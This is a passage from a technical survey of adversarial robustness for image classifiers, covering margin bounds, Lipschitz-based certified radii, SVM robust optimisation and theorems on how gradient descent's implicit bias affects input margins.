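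The standard test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) each contain 10,000 images, so the two approaches can be compared on the networks of Göring and colleagues. Both upper limits on the error hold at 95% confidence:

| Data and network | Test error | Bound by Göring and colleagues | Hoeffding bound from the labelled test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
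| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.6% |

The simple test gives the smaller upper limit on average error each time, provided that nobody used the test labels to select the network. A margin bound needs no extra data and might explain why a network generalises, but its guarantee of average error is currently far weaker than a test's.

### Where the proofs need a shared source

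Hoeffding's inequality shows that the observed error is close to its expected value for examples drawn from the test source. The proof then uses this expected value as the error rate in use, which is valid only if the data in use come from the same source. The margin bound requires the same condition because it treats the expected penalty on training examples as the expected penalty on future ones.

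Under distribution shift, accuracy on the new source can be completely different from accuracy on the original one. In the held-out example, up to 6.2% of inputs from the original source may lead to errors. If a new source produces only such inputs, accuracy on it is 0%, although the 93.8% figure still holds for the original source. Large score margins on the training data do not prevent this. Some bounds allow the source to change, but they need additional assumptions about how the two sources are related.

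Göring and colleagues say their bounds extend to distribution shift. Using features from a pretrained image network, they report an upper limit of 23.1% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 43.0% on the newer ImageNet-V2. However, they computed the second figure from labelled ImageNet-V2 images, and their classifier also used ImageNet-V2 images as its neighbours, so this is an ordinary test on a new source, and its result could not have been predicted from the first figure.

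Adversarial inputs break a different assumption of the proof, because the attacker chooses them after seeing the classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter's reversed data set, taken alone, has exactly the same distribution as the training data, but it depends on the classifier, which misclassifies all of it. For the proof to apply, unseen examples must therefore come from the same source as the training data and also be independent of the classifier.

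The linear example also has very small input margins. With 10,000 training examples, the weight vector has a length of about 600, so a new input with a score margin of 4 lies only about 0.007 from the boundary in the L2 norm, compared with the input's own length of about 5.7. An attacker could flip nearly every answer with a tiny change, even though the average error is close to zero. No classifier could be much more robust on these data, because the class centres are only 0.04 apart.

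Bartlett and colleagues connect their bound to adversarial inputs by describing the margin as how far an input must move before its label changes. That distance is the input margin, but their experiments measure the score margin. They found some connection between the two. Random noise changed 5.86% of the labels for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, compared with 0.04% for high-margin images. But random noise is not chosen to point in the worst direction, so these figures provide little evidence about attacks.

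### Support vector machines as robust optimisation

For linear classifiers there is an exact link between margins and disturbed data. A support vector machine that tolerates some training errors minimises

c‖w‖ + the sum over training points of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes. The sum penalises every point whose score margin is below 1, and the first term favours a short w and hence a wide gap. The usual formula has the square of ‖w‖, which gives the same classifiers after an adjustment of c.

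Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that this problem has the same solutions as a second problem with no preference for a short w. In the second problem, an opponent moves the training points to make the total penalty as large as possible, and training minimises this maximum. The opponent may move any point in any direction, but the distances must add up to no more than c.

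The proof is short. Moving a point by a distance d lowers its score margin by at most ‖w‖d, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖ to the penalties. The opponent can reach this maximum by using the entire budget to move one point that the classifier already gets wrong. Such a point always exists because the theorem assumes that no linear classifier fits the training data perfectly. The distances are in the L2 norm if ‖w‖ is the ordinary length. For L-infinity disturbances, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier calculation of input margins.

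This guarantee differs from a certified radius because the training points share one budget. With 1,000 training points and c = 0.5, the opponent can move one point by 0.5 or all of them by 0.0005. Letting every point move by c would allow a total movement of 1,000c, and the penalty on w might have to be up to 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues consider that version too conservative for ordinary noise, but it matches an attacker who can alter every input by up to c.

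The theorem does apply to some mismatch between training and test data, because test points can be treated as disturbed copies of training points. Suppose w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the penalties on the 1,000 training points add up to 40. If each point moves by at most 0.01, the total movement is at most 10, so the total penalty rises by at most 5 × 10 = 50, to 90. Every error adds at least 1 to the total penalty, so there are at most 90 errors. This bound assumes only that each test point is a copy of a training point with the same true class and a known limit on its displacement, so the training and test points need not come from the same source.

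For larger displacements, checking the points individually gives a tighter bound. If each point moves by up to 0.1, the budget argument allows 540 errors. But such a move lowers a score margin by at most 0.5, so only points with a margin of 0.5 or less can be misclassified afterward. Each of these had a penalty of at least 0.5 before the move, so there are at most 80 of them.

The result extends to kernel machines, which apply a linear classifier to transformed features, but the opponent then changes the features instead of the inputs. Xu and colleagues show that small changes to the inputs cause only small changes to the features if the kernel is continuous and the inputs are bounded. For the Gaussian kernel with a width of 1, an input change of 0.1 moves the features by at most 0.1. However, this kernel can always separate distinct training points perfectly, so the exact equivalence may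 fail and c‖w‖ is only an upper limit on the damage.

Xu and colleagues also use the link to prove that support vector machines generalise. They pair each test point with a nearby training point of the same class and treat the test point as a disturbed copy of the training point. The share of test points without a partner goes to zero as the samples grow, but only because both samples come from the same source. The proof divides the input space into small cells, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension. For inputs of ten numbers between 0 and 1 and a pairing distance of 0.5, there are 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, cells per class.

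Both the budget argument and the point-by-point check rely on the score having the same slope everywhere, but in a deep network the slope varies.

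## The theorem that turns a score margin into a guaranteed radius

A deep network can have a guarantee like the linear classifier's, because the proof requires only an upper limit on the slope. The Lipschitz constant is such a limit, and a short theorem uses it to give a certified radius.

### Statement and proof

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network computes for an input x. Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, so a change δ to the input changes the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖. Let m be the score margin at x, measured from the predicted class. The theorem states:

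if ‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L), the network gives x + δ the same answer as x.

For the proof, take the predicted class and any one rival. Suppose the change to the input lowers the predicted class's score by a and raises the rival's by b, so the lead shrinks by a + b. The vector of score changes has −a and b among its entries, and its Euclidean norm is at most L‖δ‖, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖. Since (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)², the sum a + b is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), and so at most √2 · L‖δ‖. This is less than m, and the lead was at least m before the change, so the lead stays positive. The same argument works for every rival, so the predicted class keeps the highest score.

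The factor √2 comes from the most efficient way to close the gap between the top two scores. If the vector of score changes can have a Euclidean length of at most 1, lowering the top score alone closes a gap of 1, while lowering it by 0.71 and raising the runner-up by 0.71 closes a gap of 1.41. A cruder proof, in which both scores could move by the full 1, would replace √2 with 2 and make every radius 29% smaller.

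Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this form of the theorem in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). Rescaling the last layer changes m and L by the same factor, so the radius stays the same.

### Other norms

The factor depends on the norm. Luo and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for the p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p. The factor is then 2^(1 − 1/p), provided that L measures both inputs and scores in that norm. For the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, the factor is 1, because any change to one score reduces the change allowed in the other by the same amount. For L-infinity it is 2, because that norm limits only the largest change, so one score can fall by the full amount while the other rises by just as much.

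An L2 certificate also implies an L-infinity certificate, but usually one with a small radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by t is a change with an L2 norm of 55.4t. An L2 radius of 0.24 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.0043, about one step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

Measuring L directly in the L-infinity norm has its own difficulty. Suppose each input has d coordinates, each 0 or 1, and a classifier must detect whether any coordinate equals 1. The rule "yes if the largest coordinate exceeds 1/2" has an input margin of 1/2 at every such input. A linear classifier that answers yes when the coordinates sum to more than 1/2 is much more fragile, because raising all d coordinates from 0 to 1/(2d) reaches the threshold.

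Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that on some data sets with d inputs, the certified radius of many deep networks is at most 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for 784 inputs. The bound applies to networks that alternate weight matrices with functions applied to one number at a time, if every layer has an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The network's true input margin can still be large. For example, a ReLU network can compute the largest input exactly, but scaling each layer down to a Lipschitz constant of 1 also shrinks the network's scores, so the margin theorem certifies only a very small radius.

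### Local slopes and a global constant

A year before the √2 version, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a certificate from the slope near each input. They present it as the first formal guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. For each rival class, they divide the predicted class's lead at x by the steepest slope of that lead within a distance R of x. The result is a valid radius only up to R, because the slope may be steeper farther out. A larger R raises this cap but may also take in steeper slopes, so the theorem uses the R that gives the largest radius. The proof adds up the slope along the straight line from x to the changed input.

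The earlier example of a score that equals 100x for positive x and x for negative x shows the benefit of the local bound. At x = −2 the score margin is 2. The slope is 1 at every point less than 2 away, so the local bound certifies every change smaller than 2, which is the exact distance to the boundary. The global constant is 100 because of the steep positive side, and dividing the margin by it gives a radius of only 0.02. Hein and Andriushchenko expect good classifiers to be nearly flat over large regions and steep in the narrow zones between classes, and the global constant reflects only the steep zones.

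They computed the local limits for networks with one hidden layer. Within a distance R of the input, the signal to a hidden unit whose incoming weights have length u varies by at most Ru, which restricts the slopes the unit can have. The resulting limits were up to 8 times smaller than those from global constants. With more layers, the calculation has to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation rises rapidly.

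Tsuzuku and colleagues accepted a global constant, L, in exchange for speed. They calculate L once, after training, and each certificate then takes a single run of the network. They also give a sharper variant that borrows the idea of treating each rival class separately. If L′ is the constant of the network before its last layer, and the last layer gives the predicted class the weights w and the rival the weights v, then the lead over that rival shrinks by at most L′‖w − v‖ per unit of distance.

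For example, let w = (3, 4) and v = (3, 3). Their difference has length 1, so the lead shrinks by at most L′ per unit. The matrix with these two rows has a spectral norm of about 6.54, so the √2 version allows the lead to shrink by up to about 9.25L′ per unit and certifies a radius about one-ninth as large. The radius is smaller because a constant for the whole list of scores does not account for the two scores responding almost identically to most changes.

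### When the bound is exact

No factor smaller than √2 would be valid for every network. The earlier linear classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, shows why. Its two-class score s is 8 at the input (3, 1), which is 1.6 from the boundary. If it gives one class the score s/2 and the other −s/2, each score has a slope of 2.5, so the pair has L = √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.54. The theorem gives 8/(√2 × 3.54) = 1.6, which is the true distance, so a smaller factor would certify inputs on the other side of the boundary.

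If the same classifier instead uses the scores s and 0, its answers and margin stay the same, but L rises to 5 and the certified radius falls to 1.13. The √2 factor allows for changes in both scores, although only s changes here. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound gives 1.6 in both cases because it uses the slope of the difference between the scores, and they show that it is exact for every linear classifier.

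For a deep network, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance to the boundary, even with the best constant. The two are equal only if the lead shrinks at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks designed so that the score has a slope of exactly 1 and therefore equals the distance.

### A margin of 0.34 and a margin of 10.2

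In a network with L = 1, a score margin of 0.34 guarantees a radius of 0.34/1.414, or 0.24. Image benchmarks often use a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, for colour values between 0 and 1, which requires a margin of 0.20. A change of size 0.141 could move a single colour value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 values by one step each.

The radius can be far smaller when L is not controlled. The easiest upper limit on L to compute is the product of the layers' constants. For a hypothetical network with 20 layers, each with a constant of 2, the product is 2²⁰, or about a million. A margin of 10.2 then certifies a radius of 0.000007, which is less than a five-hundredth of a brightness step in one colour value.

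Brau and colleagues compare two trained networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. One is a ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer image network, and the other has layers built to keep L at 1. The ResNet's margin is 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network's margin is only 0.34, but this gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The ResNet's margin is 30 times as large, yet its boundary is less than a third as far away as the other network's certified radius. This is because the ResNet's margin shrinks by about 146 per unit of distance on average, while the other network's can shrink by at most 1.41.

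The comparison covers only one image, but on that image the other network is more stable than the ResNet, because its input margin is at least 0.24 and the ResNet's is at most 0.07. The 0.07 figure also helps show how uninformative a layer product can be. If the hypothetical 20-layer network also had its boundary at 0.07, its certified radius would be about 10,000 times too small.

### Why products of layer norms are loose

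The product of the layers' constants is exact only if some change to the input receives the maximum amplification in every layer. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs form a 20-layer network with a product of about a million and a true constant of 1. For a margin of 10.2, using the product instead of the true constant reduces the guaranteed radius from 7.2 to 0.000007.

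ReLU units widen the gap. A unit with a negative input outputs zero and blocks small changes, but the product counts every unit as passing them on in full. Residual networks such as ResNet-56 add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the limits for the two parts also add. A block whose layers have a constant of 1 therefore counts as 1 + 1 = 2, even if the two parts partly cancel, and twenty such blocks give a factor of about a million.

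Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the looseness arises in an actual network. They compared four distances for each input: the margin divided by the layer-by-layer limit, the margin divided by an estimate of the true global constant, the margin divided by an estimate of the local constant, and the smallest change with which an attack flipped the answer. In a network with ordinary training, these distances grew by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82 from one to the next. The factors are approximate because the estimated constants came from the steepest slopes a search could find, and steeper ones may exist. Still, their product of 82 is close to the ratio between the median successful attack size, 0.97, and the median certified radius, 0.012, which is about 81.

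Most of the loss therefore came from multiplying layers, and very little from using a global constant instead of a local one. Hein and Andriushchenko's eightfold improvement from local limits seems to conflict with this, but some of that gain may be due to better bounding, because their global figure came from a rough calculation that treated the scores separately. The networks also differed, and a network with flatter regions would benefit more from a local limit.

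Training can remove much of the looseness. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same network to keep its margin large relative to the computed limit on L, and the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the distance at which the attack had typically succeeded against the ordinary network. For these 28 × 28 pixel images, an L2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.036. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of examples at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 with the same network, though their method needed much more computation.

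### What better estimates cost

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so every practical method gives up some accuracy, speed or generality. Luo and colleagues compare the main ones:

| Method | What it computes | Valid certificate? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | A global limit from the norm of each layer | Yes | Usually very loose |
| SeqLip | A layer product, reduced where neighbouring layers stretch different directions | Yes | Suited to particular kinds of network |
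| LipSDP | A global limit from an optimisation problem over matrices | Yes | High computing cost |
| Fast-Lip | A local limit, based on which ReLU units can switch on or off nearby | Yes | Approximate, for ReLU networks |
| CLEVER | A local estimate from the slopes at sampled points | No | The sample may miss the steepest point |
| LipMIP | The exact local constant of a ReLU network in the L1 or L-infinity norm | Yes | Feasible only for small networks |

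In the two-layer example, SeqLip's formula lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3, which is still three times the true constant. CLEVER often comes closer, but it can underestimate the slope. The radius is then too large, and an attack may succeed inside it. A program's error in computing L can have the same effect.

A better estimate only reveals robustness that the network already has. Even a perfect estimate could not have given the ResNet-56 a radius above 0.07 on the image in the comparison. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend controlling L when designing the network, usually by building every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and training for large margins under that constraint.

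For standard transformers, the global L is infinite. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows. The theorem can therefore certify a positive radius only if one limits the size of the inputs or changes the attention layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

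### Stable answers and correct answers

The proof never uses the input's true class, so a certificate shows that the classifier's answer is stable but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class while the classifier is in use.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs in a labelled test set that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues build correctness into the certificate by measuring the margin from the true class, which requires labelled data. A misclassified input then has a negative margin and gets no radius.

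Hein and Andriushchenko point out that their guarantee covers any change within the radius, including noise and sensor failures as well as any method of attack. In this respect it provides the tolerance region that speech researchers had hoped for, with a proven size. But the norm determines which changes fall inside the region, and harmless ones can fall outside. Raising every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 brightens it almost imperceptibly, but the L2 norm of this change is 0.55, more than twice the radius of 0.24. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the network will give the brighter image the same label, although it may well do so.

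Each certificate also covers only one input. Two photographs of the same cat from different angles typically differ by far more than 0.24, so a certificate for one does not guarantee the classifier's prediction for the other.

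## Theorems about the margin that ordinary training maximises

A network can have a large certified radius if its training controls the Lipschitz constant, but most engineers train networks only to fit their data. This ordinary training also enlarges a margin, although the training objective does not include one. Researchers call such a tendency to favour some of the many networks that fit the data an *implicit bias*. The bias favours a large input margin in a linear classifier, but small weights at a given score margin in a deep network. Several theorems show that favouring small weights in this way can leave the deep network's input margin far smaller than it could be.

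### What happens after the network fits its data

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss is a sum of penalties, one for each training example. An example with score margin q contributes e^(−q) to the exponential loss and log(1 + e^(−q)) to the logistic loss. These are nearly equal when q is large. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for more than two classes, behaves similarly.

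These losses never reach zero, so training keeps changing the weights after every example is correct. Suppose two examples have score margins of 2 and 5. Their exponential losses are 0.135 and 0.0067, so the example with the smaller margin counts 20 times as much. If the weights grow until all scores are four times as large, the margins become 8 and 20, and the ratio of the losses rises to about 160,000. Training then depends almost entirely on the examples with the smallest margins, and tends to raise those margins relative to the size of the weights.

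Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for *homogeneous* networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by the same factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^h Φ(θ; x) for every c > 0.

Here θ is the list of all weights and offsets, Φ(θ; x) is the output for input x, and h is the order of the network. A ReLU network with h layers has order h if only its first layer has offsets. Doubling every parameter of such a two-layer network therefore multiplies its scores by 4. To compare networks on a common scale, Lyu and Li define the *normalised margin* as the smallest score margin on the training data divided by ‖θ‖^h, where ‖θ‖ is the L2 norm of θ.

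The theorem assumes that the loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For steps of ordinary size, it requires smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

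Lyu and Li also describe where the direction of θ ends up. Every direction that it keeps returning to belongs to a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes. The problem asks for the smallest parameters that give every training example a score margin of at least 1, which is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, combine this theorem with a result by Ji and Telgarsky (2020) and state that gradient flow on a homogeneous ReLU network converges to a single such direction.

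A *stationary point*, also called a KKT point, satisfies all the constraints and the balance condition

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where ∇Φ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Each λᵢ is at least zero, and it is exactly zero unless example i has a score margin of 1. The condition means that, to first order, no small change to θ can reduce its norm without violating a constraint. For a linear classifier, every stationary point is the best solution. For a deep network it may not even be the best solution in its neighbourhood, so to say that training "maximises" the normalised margin is somewhat too strong.

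### Small weights and gentle slopes

The margin problem resembles the support vector machine problem, with ‖θ‖ in place of the length of w. In a support vector machine, the shortest w gives the widest gap because the length of w is the slope of the linear score. In a deep network, ‖θ‖ measures the total size of the weights, but the slope at an input depends on which hidden units are active there and how their effects combine.

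Vardi and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. Suppose there are 100 training inputs with 100 coordinates each. In the i-th input, coordinate i is 10 and all the others are 0. The first 50 inputs belong to class +1 and the rest to class −1. Two networks classify them, each with one hidden unit per coordinate, and both add up the first 50 units and subtract the other 50. They differ only in their hidden units:

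| | Network with offsets | Network without offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit j | max(0, 0.2xⱼ − 1) | max(0, 0.1xⱼ) |
| Score margin at every training input | 1 | 1 |
| ‖θ‖² | 204 | 101 |
| L2 input margin at every training input | 5 | about 1.4 |

With offsets, a unit stays at zero until its coordinate exceeds 5, so small changes to the 99 zero coordinates have no effect. Without offsets, all 99 of those units are at their threshold. For an input of class +1, raising each of the 50 coordinates of class −1 by 0.2 lowers the score by 50 × 0.02 = 1, to zero. The L2 norm of this change is 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.4. The network without offsets is nevertheless the better solution to the margin problem because its parameters are smaller. In the same construction with 10,000 coordinates, the input margin is 50 with offsets and still about 1.4 without them.

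Dividing a score margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a proven link between the normalised margin and the input margin. Lyu and Li rescale the parameters so that ‖θ‖ = 1. For a fully connected ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant is then at most 1, so the rescaled score margin is itself a certified radius. In the example, this radius is 1/204, or about 0.005, for the network with offsets, and 1/101, or about 0.01, for the one without. These guarantees are correct, but they are about 1,000 and 140 times smaller than the true input margins, respectively, and they rank the two networks in the wrong order. The bound is weak because it uses the steepest slope that weights of a given total size could produce.

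An experiment by Lyu and Li suggests that a larger normalised margin can still improve robustness. They trained a four-layer image network on MNIST and used an attack to estimate its L2 input margins at several stages. Between the 38th and the 10,000th pass through the data, the normalised margin grew about 21-fold. On the training images, the final network withstood the attack clearly better than the earliest one. On the test images, the two performed almost identically against changes smaller than about 0.2, and the final network did better only against larger ones. From pass 935 to pass 10,000, the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold, but robustness at some sizes of change did not improve. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's slope may also have changed during training. Training for that long required special numerical methods because the loss fell to about 10^(−882).

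### The proof that two-layer networks become fragile

The two networks in the table are hand-built, and training need not produce either. The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every stationary point of the margin problem for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes n training inputs with d coordinates, all of L2 norm √d, and at least a fixed share c of them in each class. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs.

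Under these assumptions, a single vector z can change the predicted class of every training input. Subtracting z from any training input of class +1 lowers its score from 1 to −1 or less, and adding z to any of class −1 raises its score from −1 to 1 or more. The L2 norm of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²n)). However, a network with one hidden unit per training input, built like the network with offsets, can withstand changes with L2 norm proportional to √d. No classifier can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because two inputs of norm √d are at most 2√d apart.

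If the inner products stay bounded and n grows in proportion to d, the norm of z stays bounded while the achievable input margin grows as √d. For random inputs, the theorem allows n to grow only about as fast as √d, so the bound on the norm of z grows roughly as d^(1/4). With 10,000 coordinates, the bound on its norm is 10 and the robust network's margin is 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

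The main step of the proof applies the balance condition to each hidden unit. If unit j has the output weight vⱼ, its incoming weights and its offset must be

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if the unit is active at xᵢ, 0 if it is inactive, and something in between at the threshold. The weights are therefore a combination of training inputs, and the same coefficients determine the offset. Since xᵢ·xᵢ = d, a training input contributes d times as much to the unit's response to that input as to the offset. This rules out the large negative offsets that protect the robust network.

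Vardi and colleagues then show that every training example has a score margin of exactly 1. They take an input of class +1 and subtract z, a small multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ. This does not increase the signal to any hidden unit with a positive output weight, so these units cannot raise the score. The signal to each unit with a negative output weight increases or stays the same. The first part of the change brings any inactive units in this second group up to their threshold, and the rest makes the group lower the score by at least 2 in total. Because z combines small movements along all the training inputs, it can be much shorter than a change along one of them.

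Since z depends only on the training data, the same change works against every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach on those data, whatever its width or starting weights. This matches the common observation that one change often makes a trained network misclassify many inputs and also works against other networks.

Vardi and colleagues tested whether the effect persists with more training data than the theorem allows. They drew random inputs with d coordinates, for d from 100 to 1,000, gave them random labels, and trained networks with 1,000 hidden units until the loss was below 10^(−30). The largest training sets had d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. A single change with a norm far below √d changed the predicted class of every example whose score margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of each training set. Varying the width from 100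 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The theorem's limit on the number of training examples may therefore be an artefact of the proof. However, the experiment concerns only the training points, because random labels give a network nothing to learn about new inputs.

### Accurate on new inputs and still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to new inputs. The data come from k clusters, each belonging to a single class. The cluster centres have norm √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate. The network again has two layers, ReLU activations and any width.

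If the number of training examples is at least k(ln d)² and d is large enough, then with high probability every stationary point of the margin problem has low error on new inputs. This result favours ordinary training, since a wide network could also fit the training data and fail on new data. However, with high probability the same networks are fragile, because one vector with a norm of at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)) flips their answers on almost all new inputs, where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. For the same data, there is a two-layer network that withstands changes of √d/8.

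A classifier can be accurate on these data without being fragile. When the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and stable under changes proportional to √d. Frei and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the trained network to a linear classifier that adds up the centres of class +1 and subtracts those of class −1. Near any input, this classifier responds to movement along all k centres, so an attacker can combine k small movements. The robust network responds only to movement along the centre of the input's own cluster. With a small, fixed number of clusters, the attacker gains only a constant factor, and the theorem does not prove fragility.

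### When training does find robust networks

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) keeps almost the same data but changes the hidden units. An ordinary unit outputs max(0, w·x), while the new unit outputs max(0, w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1), for some power p ≥ 1. For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary output multiplied by (cos θ)^(p−1), where θ is the angle between w and x. The network is still homogeneous, but its units now respond weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from w.

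For example, suppose one class consists of six clusters with centres at right angles. A unit that points towards their average has a cosine of 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 with each centre. With p = 3, its response to each centre falls to a sixth of the ordinary value. A unit that points straight at one centre keeps its full response to that centre. Larger powers therefore favour separate units for separate clusters, as in the robust networks above.

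Min and Vidal compare two explicit classifiers on K clusters whose centres have norm 1. A classifier with one ordinary unit per class, pointing at the average of that class's centres, fails under changes slightly larger than 1/√K, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.03 for 1,000. A classifier with one unit per cluster and p ≥ 2 withstands changes up to almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two centres. Both results require little noise or a very high dimension.

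These proofs concern hand-built formulas. Min and Vidal conjecture that gradient flow from small starting weights finds the average-based classifier when p = 1 and the cluster-based one when p is 3 or somewhat more. They prove part of this for the early phase of training on data with a single example at each centre. In that setting, units close to the average direction move closer to it when p = 1 and away from it when p ≥ 3. Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions matched the conjecture. In networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, larger values of p increased resistance to the attacks tried, without lowering test accuracy. But the units did not learn individual digits, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement.

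Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, describe the conjectured step as proven, a stronger claim than Min and Vidal make. Smorodinsky et al. themselves prove that training reaches a robust boundary, but only for a network with two ReLU units and fixed output weights, trained on two inputs at −1 and +1 on a line. Once the network classifies both inputs correctly, gradient flow and gradient descent move the boundary towards 0, where the input margin is 1, its largest possible value.

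With gradient descent, the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights and offsets of the two units. The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, while the denominator grows only as fast as ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

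Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and think faster convergence in larger networks is highly improbable. But slow convergence can still give a reasonable margin. If the numerator is 1 and the denominator is ln t, the boundary is 0.14 from its best position after a thousand steps, which gives an input margin of 0.86. After a million steps, the distance is 0.07 and the margin is 0.93.

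The optimiser's implicit bias also matters when training on attacked inputs. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study linear classifiers trained on the worst permitted change to each example. With very small steps, gradient descent approaches the classifier with the smallest L2 norm among those that withstand all these changes on the training data. An L-infinity attack, however, reduces the score margin by an amount that depends on the sum of the absolute weights. A method that keeps this sum small can therefore do better on attacked test inputs, particularly when only a few coordinates determine the class. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends to do this, and it generalised better than gradient descent in their simulations with L-infinity attacks.

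### From two layers to large networks

Only the theorem of Lyu and Li covers deep networks, and many large networks do not satisfy its assumptions. A network with offsets beyond the first layer is not homogeneous. A residual network is not homogeneous either, because doubling the weights changes the output of a block but not the copy of the input that the shortcut adds to it. Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin grow in image networks with offsets, but they have no proof for that case. The theorem also describes the limit as training continues forever, and practical training stops long before that limit.

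The fragility theorems require data quite unlike photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples, but for inputs of that size the condition of Vardi and colleagues would allow at most 1,024, even if all were exactly orthogonal, and only 18 if inner products were as large as √d ≈ 55. Another version of the theorem limits only the number of examples with the smallest score margin, but in their experiment nearly all the training examples had that margin.

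The data condition of Frei and colleagues is also strict at this size. If the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal and 78 apart, and a typical input lies at a distance of about 1 from its centre, the condition allows at most nine clusters. Photographs of cats vary far more than the inputs in such clusters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, the condition allows no clusters.

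The negative theorems rule out any proof that margin maximisation in parameter space always produces near-optimal robustness. They give examples of homogeneous networks that fit their data and satisfy the conditions of the margin problem, but have smaller input margins than necessary. Neither these theorems nor the positive results establish whether a particular large network is robust, which requires bounding that network's input margin directly.

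## Guarantees from bounding a region or averaging over noise

A certificate from the margin theorem depends on an upper bound on the network's slope, and for ordinary networks that bound is usually far too large to be useful. Two other methods don't need this bound. Bound propagation calculates how far the scores can move while the input stays within a given region. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The vote shares change slowly as the input changes, even if the network is very steep.

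### Passing a region through the network

Suppose a network has a single input x and two hidden units, max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, x). The score margin, which is the lead of one class over the other, is three times the first unit, minus the second. At x = 1 the units are 0.5 and 1, so the margin is 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

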